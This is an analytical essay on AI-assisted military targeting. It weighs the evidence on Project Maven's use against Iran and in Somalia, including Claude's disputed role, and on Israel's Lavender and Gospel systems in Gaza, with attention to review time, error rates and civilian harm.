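All of this can work without a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes ordinary text. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring one, Anthropic's Claude, onto classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that such models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and could find patterns over time in thousands of detections. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for building assistants. A 2023 Palantir demonstration video of planned features shows an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield and receiving proposed courses of action.

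Official statements about the war with Iran are much less specific. In a sworn declaration, Stanley said that AI had helped the military fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. Neither statement attributes a particular task to Claude.

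Press accounts go further, but they conflict on Claude's role. Military Times reported that Claude "semi-autonomously" ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, but gave no source for either claim. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that does not recommend targets directly, but helps coordinate Maven's other modules and makes them simpler for the operator to use. The article, which relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, also argues that Maven was combining data and assessing damage before it had a language model.

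Maven had those functions before Palantir installed Claude, so it can run without Claude, but this does not show what Claude did afterwards. The two accounts may also conflict less than they appear to, because an assistant that summarises the output of other modules has to list some targets first, and an officer in a hurry may read only those. Claude could plausibly have influenced engagement priority, though no official has confirmed it.

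The claim about legal justifications has less support. The closest function CSIS describes is a policy library, searchable with a language model, for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies. That is legal and administrative work, but it does not address whether an attack is lawful. If Claude did draft justifications for strikes, the military lawyer would receive the facts and the argument from the same system and would need another source to check either. The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products, after a contract dispute with Anthropic.

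### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's value is a staffing comparison. Probasco reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, matched the performance of the "time-critical" targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000. CSET repeated the comparison in a 2026 report that Probasco co-wrote, and CSIS quoted it from her earlier paper, so the three publications provide only one piece of evidence.

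The comparison is between exercises and a war. Scarlet Dragon begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The soldiers follow the real steps of finding, identifying, ranking and assigning targets, but no civilians live near the practice targets, so no civilian deaths would reveal a mistake.

It is also unclear what "performance" covers. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco did not set out to publish operational details, and she does not give the rate of false positives, the share of nominations that reviewers rejected or an estimate of civilian harm for either cell. The result therefore supports a claim about output per person, but not about the quality of the decisions. It also may not apply to an air campaign, because the corps worked mainly on artillery and missile fire. CSET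 describes air strikes as significantly more complex to plan, because each needs aircraft, crews, refuelling and often escorts.

Other versions of the claim give different ratios. Hvylya, summarising an article in The Economist, quotes retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, as saying that staff had planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. That is a tenfold saving, whereas the exercise comparison implies a hundredfold one. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that 50 to 100 people had taken six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war, while in the Iran war one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, this is a 1,200- to 2,400-fold saving in labour per target. The three claims plainly do not count the same work, and Sankar was describing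 his own company's product.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence concerns speed and staff numbers. As a rough calculation, suppose the two cells handled equal numbers of targets, so that the smaller one had a hundredth of the staff time for each. Suppose also that Cukor's 3 per cent applied to the 2003 cell, and that Maven took over all the data collection. Analysis time per target would still fall by two thirds, from 3 per cent of the old staff time per target to 1 per cent. That might be enough to maintain rigour and judgement if the software also makes analysis faster, for example by counting vehicles, but the staffing comparison doesn't show whether it is.

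### How many targets a day

Manson's figures for Maven's capacity are higher than any published strike rate. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives them as about 1,000 targets a day before Maven had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official quoted in her book described the same steps as a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models, which implies a starting point of around 100 a day.

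The targets "processed" may include some that staff looked at and dismissed, since processing a target does not mean striking it. A high figure would be reassuring if staff dismissed most of them. The table gives the reported tempo of US strikes on Iran, with averages calculated from the totals.

| Period of the campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
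| First 96 hours | over 2,000 | about 500 |
| After three weeks | no total given | 300 to 500 |
| First 38 days | over 13,000 | about 340 |

The 96-hour figure is Stanley's, and the range after three weeks is a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The 38-day total comes from a White House count of 8 April. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, that count included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House said all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but news organisations reported visible destruction of civilian buildings.

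The pace of strikes was exceptional on the first day. If US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 2,000 in the first 96, they averaged about 330 a day over the three days after the first, close to the rate for the whole period. The first day's total was probably so high partly because staff had prepared many targets before the war. In Joshi's account of US planning, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with no-strike lists, and planners draw on it later. Staff therefore need not have reviewed all thousand targets for the first time that day, but someone should check each record again shortly before the attack. An out-of-date record appears to have led to the strike on a school in Minab on that first day.

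### What the pace does to review time

As an illustration, a cell of 20 people, the size of the one in Scarlet Dragon, would have 14,400 minutes a day between them if each worked 12 hours. At Manson's figures of 1,000 and 5,000 targets a day, that is 14.4 and 2.9 minutes per target. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, it would be about 42 minutes. These are upper limits, because they assume that all 20 people only review targets and that one person checks each target. Central Command has far more than 20 staff, so the figures do not describe the actual review time in the war.

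Averages hide a second problem. Nominations do not arrive at neat intervals, and some take much longer to check than others, so cases pile up well before reviewers reach their limit. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order, with random arrivals and random checking times. If λ is the average number of cases arriving per hour and μ the average number the reviewer can finish per hour, then over the long run

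mean time from arrival to decision = 1 / (μ − λ), provided that λ is smaller than μ.

A reviewer who needs 10 minutes a case on average can finish six an hour, so μ is 6.

| Cases arriving per hour (λ) | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time from arrival to decision | Mean number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3.3 hours | 19 |
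| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 59 |

An increase of only 14 per cent, from 5 cases an hour to 5.7, more than triples the delay. The reviewer still spends 10 minutes on each case, and the rest of the delay is waiting time. A three-hour wait may not matter for a fixed depot, but the lorries that stopped in the orchard would probably have left by then.

If six or more cases arrive an hour, the queue in this model never reaches a stable length. A cell of 20 people working 12-hour days and spending 10 minutes on each check can finish 1,440 cases a day. If 5,000 arrived each day, the backlog would grow by 3,560 a day. To keep up, the cell would need more reviewers, shorter checks, or a rule for discarding some nominations unread.

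Shorter checks are tempting because they reduce delays so much. If the reviewer facing 5.7 cases an hour cuts the average check from 10 minutes to 8, the mean time to a decision falls from 3.3 hours to about 33 minutes. A supervisor would see the backlog shrink, but no measure of speed would show what the reviewer had skipped, perhaps a second image. A real staff can ease the problem by sharing one queue among many reviewers and taking urgent cases first, but it cannot approve more cases than it has time to check.

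Manson gives the example of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. He had little evidence besides the software's output, so his approval was a weak check even if every target was correct. The story leaves open whether any of the accepted targets were wrong, so it does not prove automation bias in the strict sense.

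Probasco reports that soldiers have also overruled Maven by switching algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. A drop across many detections is easier to notice than one wrong detection in a fast-moving list, and the soldiers had the authority and time to act on it.

### How often the detections are right

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cited in 2026. In that data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* links the lowest figure to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change how the ground looks.

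Maven may well have improved since the 2023–2024 exercises. CSIS says Maven's performance has risen dramatically but gives no new accuracy rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war with Iran. The older figures are therefore weak evidence about the system US forces used in the war, though press coverage still relied on them.

The model's 2024 figure of 60 per cent correct does not separate false positives from false negatives, and neither does the figure for human analysts, who were wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If analysts and the model find the same blurred images difficult, human review will catch fewer errors than the two percentages suggest.

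Concealment affects detection, as weather does. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets his operators face, because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing his own equipment, not Maven. A detection model might do better against Iran's large fixed bases, which are harder to hide, but recognising a base does not establish that every building in it is still military.

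A model's confidence score can mislead reviewers further. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force targeting model that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, with a confidence score of 90 per cent. He said it had been trained on the wrong data. Reviewers who trusted the score would expect about 100 errors in 1,000 detections, but there would be about 750. If staff saved time by checking only low-confidence cases, they would miss most of the errors.

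### When the model changes in service

The weather problem is one reason Maven's developers keep changing it. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which companies developed software, soldiers tested it in an exercise, and the results shaped the next version. When soldiers noticed that shifting weather had reduced an algorithm's accuracy, they worked with the developers to make it more accurate in different conditions. A separate company, MORSE Corporation, carried out continuous testing.

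This fits periodic updating, but it does not show that Maven learns from each click. Ninety days is also a long time in a war. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, less than half of one cycle. A force that meets new terrain or camouflage in the first week needs a faster update or must do without the model, and a faster update leaves less time for testing. An accuracy rate measured in January may not hold for the February version, which may be better on average but worse at a particular task, such as recognising vehicles at night.

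The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and ran much of Project Maven, was beta testing a way for units to build models "on the ground" from what their drones and hand-held sensors record (Defense One, 2025). Such a model could match local conditions closely, but it would start from fewer examples, and a unit in combat is poorly placed to run an independent test.

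New versions need new, correctly labelled training images, and analysts already label images as part of their work. An agency official told SpaceNews that the agency was making the production of training data part of analysts' normal workflow. The agency could then easily treat every accepted nomination as a correct label, though the public evidence does not show that Maven does this.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 detections, of which 600 are right and 400 wrong. If careful reviewers accept all the correct detections and reject 300 of the wrong ones, one in seven of the remaining 700 labels is false. If reviewers accept everything, two in five of the 1,000 labels are false, and training on them teaches the next model the same mistakes. The record would leave out any targets the model missed, because reviewers can only accept or reject the boxes it drew.

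Testing could hide the damage if engineers scored the next model against those accepted labels. Repeating the old errors would raise the model's score, so its measured accuracy could rise while its real accuracy stayed the same or fell. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a separate set of test images labelled by people who have not seen the model's answers, preferably using better evidence than the original picture. Labelling these images takes analysts away from current targets and uses time they could spend on review.

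### The case for speed

Supporters of Maven point to the information that slow analysis misses. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its imagery. Some of the unread material could reveal a launcher about to fire, and some could show that a supposed barracks now houses families. Software that processes more of it could reduce both missed threats and misidentified homes.

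Slow targeting has also led to terrible mistakes. CSET points to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which both happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. It also warns that staff who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides can end up with conflicting versions, and so risk hitting civilians or friendly forces. Cukor similarly argued to the technology companies he recruited that AI would make attacks more precise by helping people do their work better. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the early use of AI reduced harm in Somalia.

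Delay can also hinder military operations. One CSET report author saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated by the three- or four-day cycle for planning air strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted to move a couple of dozen known targets up the list. His complaint about the wait does not show that any of those targets escaped, still less that a legal or identification check was to blame. Much of the cycle is spent matching weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. Software could shorten that work without reducing the time for checking whether the target is lawful.

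The case for speed is stronger with moving targets. Manson recounts an episode in Ukraine in which US staff identified what they believed was a mobile Russian missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. The target might well have got away during an hour-long review. The episode shows that a fast process can succeed, but it doesn't show a slow one letting a target escape.

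David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, thinks the important distinction is between AI that supports the attack process and AI that controls it. On that view, speed is acceptable as long as commanders and operators keep real judgement over the use of force. Joshi, by contrast, grants the "operational excellence" but sees no mechanism connecting the targets to the aims of the war, and faster review would not provide one.

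How much human judgement remains depends on how armed forces use the time they save. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in May that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the geospatial agency, had said in a speech that one targeting cell cut the time between detecting and engaging a target from hours to minutes in an exercise. He also described an Army "vision" of units making 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. Whitworth and Probasco both presented this as a goal, although Newswav later reported that Maven could already do it. If a cell of 20 people reached that rate, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

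## Somalia before and after Maven: did civilian harm fall?

Exercises can measure how fast a targeting cell works, but testing whether the software spares civilians requires data from real strikes. Somalia is one of the few places where anyone has tried this. US forces had been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab there for about a decade when, according to Manson's book, Maven's detection models arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. In November 2026 Shabibi compared the two years on either side of that date, using strike records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars and the US news site The Intercept published the analysis together.

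The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the full article. The figures for deaths per strike and those in the last column were calculated by division.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
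| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, quotes the article's later total as "a minimum of 79". Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but accepts that other changes contributed to the rise.

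### How Airwars counted

Airwars compiles its records from public material. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), which used those records, lists the sources as US and Somali news reports, US military statements, the work of Amnesty International and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, answers to freedom-of-information requests, and Somali posts on Twitter. It left out claims that Airwars had judged unsubstantiated and counted 329 likely US air strikes. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245 of them. The other 84, about a quarter, were attributed to the United States only by other sources.

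New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* describes a trade-off in counting American strikes in a country where several air forces operate. Broad criteria capture undeclared American strikes, but they can also lead researchers to attribute another country's attack to the United States.

Airwars also grades each claim of civilian harm. A "fair" claim has two or more credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby, while a "weak" one has a single source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 deaths since 2007 in claims that it rated fair or that US forces confirmed. The two minimums in Shabibi's comparison total 104 deaths for four years alone, so they probably include some weaker claims.

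Part of the increase could therefore be due to better reporting. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty investigated five strikes in detail and found 14 civilian deaths. Such investigations can uncover deaths that nobody would have recorded in 2016. A minimum count can also be too low, because it leaves out deaths that no journalist or website learned of.

The official count of civilian casualties is too small to show whether harm fell. In February 2020 AFRICOM maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018. By that count, US forces killed no civilians before Maven and two after it. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that the command had tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. AFRICOM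 accepts responsibility only when the evidence shows that it more likely than not caused the harm. The Intercept (2019) also inferred from an internal document and a former commander's remarks that AFRICOM might be classing all men of military age as combatants.

### More strikes, or worse strikes?

If the 153 later strikes had been as deadly on average as the earlier ones, they would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike for the other 19.

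The total number of civilian deaths reflects the danger to people who live under the strikes. The number of deaths per strike is closer to what the software's supporters claim, which is that a given attack harms fewer bystanders. The total can rise while the rate falls, because software that makes each strike safer may also make many more strikes possible. With 153 strikes, the rate would have had to fall by 58 per cent, to 0.16 deaths per strike, to keep the number of deaths at 25.

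How much of the total can be attributed to Maven depends on why there were more strikes. Shabibi points out that software meant to find more targets and process them faster would be expected to lead to more strikes. If the software caused even some of the extra strikes, the deaths in those strikes should be attributed to it, however careful each strike was. A supporter could reply that the extra strikes weakened al-Shabaab and so saved people the group would have killed. Nobody has counted those people, and neither the total nor the rate includes them.

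The rise in the rate could be due to chance. One in seven of the 64 strikes before Maven is about 9, and one in five of the 153 after is about 31. If the chance of harming civilians had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would still occur about a quarter of the time. Harmful strikes became more frequent but not deadlier. Using the same rounded figures, they killed an average of 2.8 people each before Maven and 2.5 after.

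### What else changed in 2017

Maven arrived during a change in policy. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", initially for at least 180 days, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, and that alone could raise the number of deaths per strike, because commanders could now approve strikes they would previously have had to refuse.

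It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, which removes a wait but means one fewer person reads the target folder. Contractors took on more of the work. AFRICOM told reporters that contractors might operate an armed drone but could not decide to use its weapons. A former contractor said in The Elephant (2020) that those who supply intelligence for strikes are already "part of the kill chain".

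Attitudes may also have mattered. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. A result from Somalia may not apply to a more closely supervised campaign.

The yearly figures suggest that policy drove at least the first part of the increase, because strikes rose most steeply in 2017 and Maven was in Somalia only for the last month of that year. The Mail & Guardian reported that Amnesty counted 14 air strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. AFRICOM's total for 2019 was 63, according to The Intercept (2020). Civilian harm later fell while Trump was still in office. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, relaying another Airwars report, put the drop at 75 per cent after the pandemic began in 2020. If US forces were still using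 Maven then, something other than the software caused the drop.

The "before" period is also an imperfect baseline, because the rules for strikes changed during it. According to The War Horse, the Obama administration widened the grounds for strikes in 2016 to include protecting African troops, though it kept the requirements on identity and bystanders. The two years before Maven also include about eight months under Trump's looser rules, so the earlier rate of 0.39 probably already reflects some of their effect.

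To isolate Maven's effect, one would compare the later rate with the rate in the same two years, under the same rules, without the software. If that missing rate is r, then

effect of Maven on deaths per strike = 0.52 − r.

Nobody observed r, the deaths per strike that would have occurred under the looser rules without Maven, so the Airwars data cannot show whether Maven added or prevented deaths. If the looser rules made no difference, r would have stayed at 0.39, and Maven added about 19 deaths over 153 strikes. If the rules alone would have raised r to 0.70, Maven prevented about 28 deaths.

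The calculation also treats all 153 strikes as aided by Maven, but the number that were remains secret. If Maven played a part in one strike in five and halved the harm in those, the overall rate would fall by only a tenth. A change that small would be indistinguishable from the effects of other changes in those years.

### The claim that software makes attacks more precise

Colonel Cukor promised greater precision when recruiting companies for Project Maven, and Palantir still promises it. A company spokesperson told Shabibi that its "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians and that US forces could now win wars in a "responsible, precise" manner. The statement contains no figures, and the article includes no response from the Pentagon.

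Supporters do offer a plausible mechanism for reducing civilian harm. A model that processes more video could show a commander that a family has moved into a target building, or that the vehicle under surveillance is the wrong one. But more detections can also lead to more attacks, as a 2019 case from Syria shows.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an attack during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who survived, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim,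 then opened a second review and never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and someone then mistakenly treated it as hostile. Without the detection, nobody would have had the chance to make that mistake. Software that reduces false negatives gives people more objects to judge, and during a raid they have very little time for each. When a detection leads someone to call off an attack, there is no damage for witnesses to report, so the public record is bound to contain more accounts like Barakat's.

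Manson's book reports that the first Maven models were right less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures make a large gain in precision in 2018 hard to believe, although the models may have done better in Somalia, because their developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. These were early detection models, so their record is poor evidence about the much larger system that US forces used against Iran.

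### What a fair test would need

As a first step, researchers could split the 64 earlier strikes in Airwars' existing data into those before and after March 2017. If the rate of civilian harm jumped then, nine months before Maven, the new rules would be the likelier cause. The answer would be rough, because only about nine of those strikes harmed civilians.

A better answer would require a record for each strike of whether the software nominated the target, which version was used, and whether an analyst had already found the target by other means. The Pentagon rarely discloses even whether the software nominated the target. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped to identify targets for a set of strikes in Iraq and Syria, which Airwars describes as the first such public statement about individual strikes. The US military later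 admitted that it had killed civilians in those strikes. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* cites a report from late 2024 for two deaths, while Airwars cites a mid-2025 review in which the military admitted one. Even for these strikes, nobody outside the military can tell whether the software had marked the place where civilians died.

The record would also have to cover other factors that affect civilian harm. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, a regional network, examined 884 US and coalition air operations in Airwars data from four countries. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the network linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders could accept, and that night attacks caused the largest share of casualties. A fair comparison would match strikes on all of these factors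 and on how long staff had to decide. Otherwise, if units used Maven mostly for hurried attacks on moving vehicles, the software would appear dangerous because those attacks were already more dangerous.

The military does hold such detail. According to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, the secret inquiry into the strike of 1 April 2018 blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a strike cell whose members considered themselves inexperienced. It also found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. The Airwars totals count this case as one strike and two deaths in the "after Maven" column.

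Researchers would need records of the strikes and of the target nominations that reviewers rejected, along with the reasons for rejecting them, because greater precision may mean that some attacks never take place. The people who assess the harm, perhaps the Pentagon's own civilian-harm staff, should interview witnesses and should not know whether software was involved. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* notes that when AFRICOM decided in 2026 that it could not link deaths near the Somali town of Jamaame to its strikes, it did not specify whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

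The cleanest design would compare areas where units have received the software with similar areas where units are still waiting for it. Suppose that, under the same new rules, harmful strikes rise from 14 to 20 per cent of all strikes in an area that receives the software, and from 14 to 25 per cent in a similar area without it. The software would appear to have prevented some harm, but a before-and-after comparison of the first area alone would make it look harmful. If commanders drew lots to decide which unit got the software first, the two areas would be less likely to differ in ways nobody had recorded.

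The small number of strikes also makes a fall in civilian harm hard to detect. A study would need about 680 strikes with the software and 680 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from one harmful strike in five to one in seven, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. In its 2020 review, Airwars listed just over 280 declared and alleged US actions in Somalia over thirteen years.

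The war with Iran was easily large enough, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, so there are hardly any strikes without Maven to compare them with. Researchers could still compare the targets that Maven nominated with those that analysts had found first, if someone recorded which were which.

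## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza: errors in identifying people and buildings

Maven's early detection models labelled objects, such as a vehicle near a village. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army also used software in Gaza to score people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. The war there began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 240.

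Most of the public evidence comes from officers who spoke anonymously. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published two investigations with its sister publication, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) quotes six officers who served in the war. The Guardian also covered the six officers' testimony, but +972 had shared it with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so that coverage is not a second source. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a later Washington Post report, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

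### From a score to a bombed house

The Gospel, "Habsora" in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. According to The Washington Post, it combines the estimates of hundreds of algorithms and lets analysts search a shared store of intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. If a proposal passes an analyst's check, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the stock of targets ready for attack.

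Lavender proposes people as targets. Abraham's sources said it rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Engineers trained it on data about known members, and it searches the rest of the population for the same characteristics. People who described the scoring to The Washington Post said a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

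Neither account establishes whether Lavender changes as it is used. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had written a book under a pen name about a similar "target machine". People first choose the characteristics it uses, and the machine later finds its own, but the book does not mention Lavender.

Abraham reports that a third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked listed people and alerted a targeting officer when one of them seemed to have entered his family home, and that the officer then marked the house for bombing. The order in which men came home could therefore determine the order in which they were attacked, whatever their importance. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

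### Four disputed points

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The table compares the IDF's position with the two press accounts.

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | The Washington Post | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
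| Names | Up to about 37,000, most of them junior | A "large volume", with no total | No list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Errors | About 10% of the people marked | No overall rate | Denies that any such system exists |
| Review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was male | Three minutes to five hours, but at times only a check that the target was male, or no check | Analysts must verify every target independently |
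| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | 15 or 20, and for a time 5 | About 15, according to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence | A separate assessment for each target |

The word "database" does not contradict the officers, because a database can hold a score for each person. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military's denial that it predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a machine that detects "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. An Israeli intelligence official also told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on recommendations from the military's "big data processing" systems.

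The dispute over review time matters most for human oversight. The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, B., and covers only one step, because someone still had to examine the expected civilian harm before the attack. Kahn and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They argued that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The only source they cite is Dwoskin's article.

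That article partly supports them. Many analysts had to vet nominations from the Gospel and Lavender, which took at least three minutes. Before the war, the military required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but it reduced this to one at the outset of the war. One person told The Washington Post that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

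Some reviews therefore probably took longer than seconds, but there is good evidence that others were about that short. This evidence is weaker than two separate investigations would suggest, because the same anonymous sources may have spoken to both. The explanation from Kahn and colleagues is also compatible with very short reviews, since a commander who accepts a given error rate may therefore let analysts check less, as Abraham's sources described.

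B. said that a voice was enough to establish whether someone was male. This check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a phone had been passed to another man. Other sources said they had to treat the software's output essentially as an order, so they also lacked the authority to refuse it.

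Former officials told The Washington Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a senior commander who read only the report could not tell which findings needed closer checking.

### How a small error rate spoils a long list

Abraham's sources used an error rate of 10 per cent to mean that one in ten people on the list was not a fighter. The same figure could also mean that the software wrongly flags one in ten of the civilians it screens, which would be far worse because civilians greatly outnumber fighters.

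Suppose, with invented figures, that software screens 500,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and finds 90 per cent of the fighters. Let N be the number of people screened, M the number of fighters, s the share of fighters found and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of non-fighters wrongly flagged. Then

share of the list that is wrong = f(N − M) / [f(N − M) + sM].

| False-positive rate | Fighters on the list | Non-fighters on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
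|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64% | 27,000 | about 3,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 27,000 | 4,700 | 15% |
| 5% | 27,000 | 23,500 | 47% |

If a model correctly cleared 95 per cent of non-fighters, nearly half of the people on its list would still be non-fighters. To keep that share to 10 per cent, the model could flag no more than about one non-fighter in 157. If the same 30,000 fighters lived among two million people, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would make 42 per cent of the list wrong.

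The reported 10 per cent error rate came from intelligence staff checking a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had nominated. Abraham's sources said the army approved sweeping use of the lists about two weeks into the war because of this result. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 misidentified people, though nobody has published how many of those listed the army attacked.

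The list's 37,000 names can be roughly checked against an Israeli estimate, given by +972 Magazine, of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. The list also covered Islamic Jihad, whose members may account for some or all of the difference. If the list had covered only Hamas and the estimate were right, at least 7,000 names, or 19 per cent, would have been wrong.

It is also unclear how the 10 per cent compares with the army's older method, in which officers built each case by hand, because no error rate for that method has been published. B. preferred the software's judgement to that of "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and a grieving analyst might have made more mistakes. A fair comparison would have required applying both methods to the same people.

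### Who moved the threshold

"Col. Yoav" said in his lecture that his staff ranked the results and set the score threshold. B. told Abraham that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at the staff to bring more. He said the number of potential targets peaked at 37,000 and kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative.

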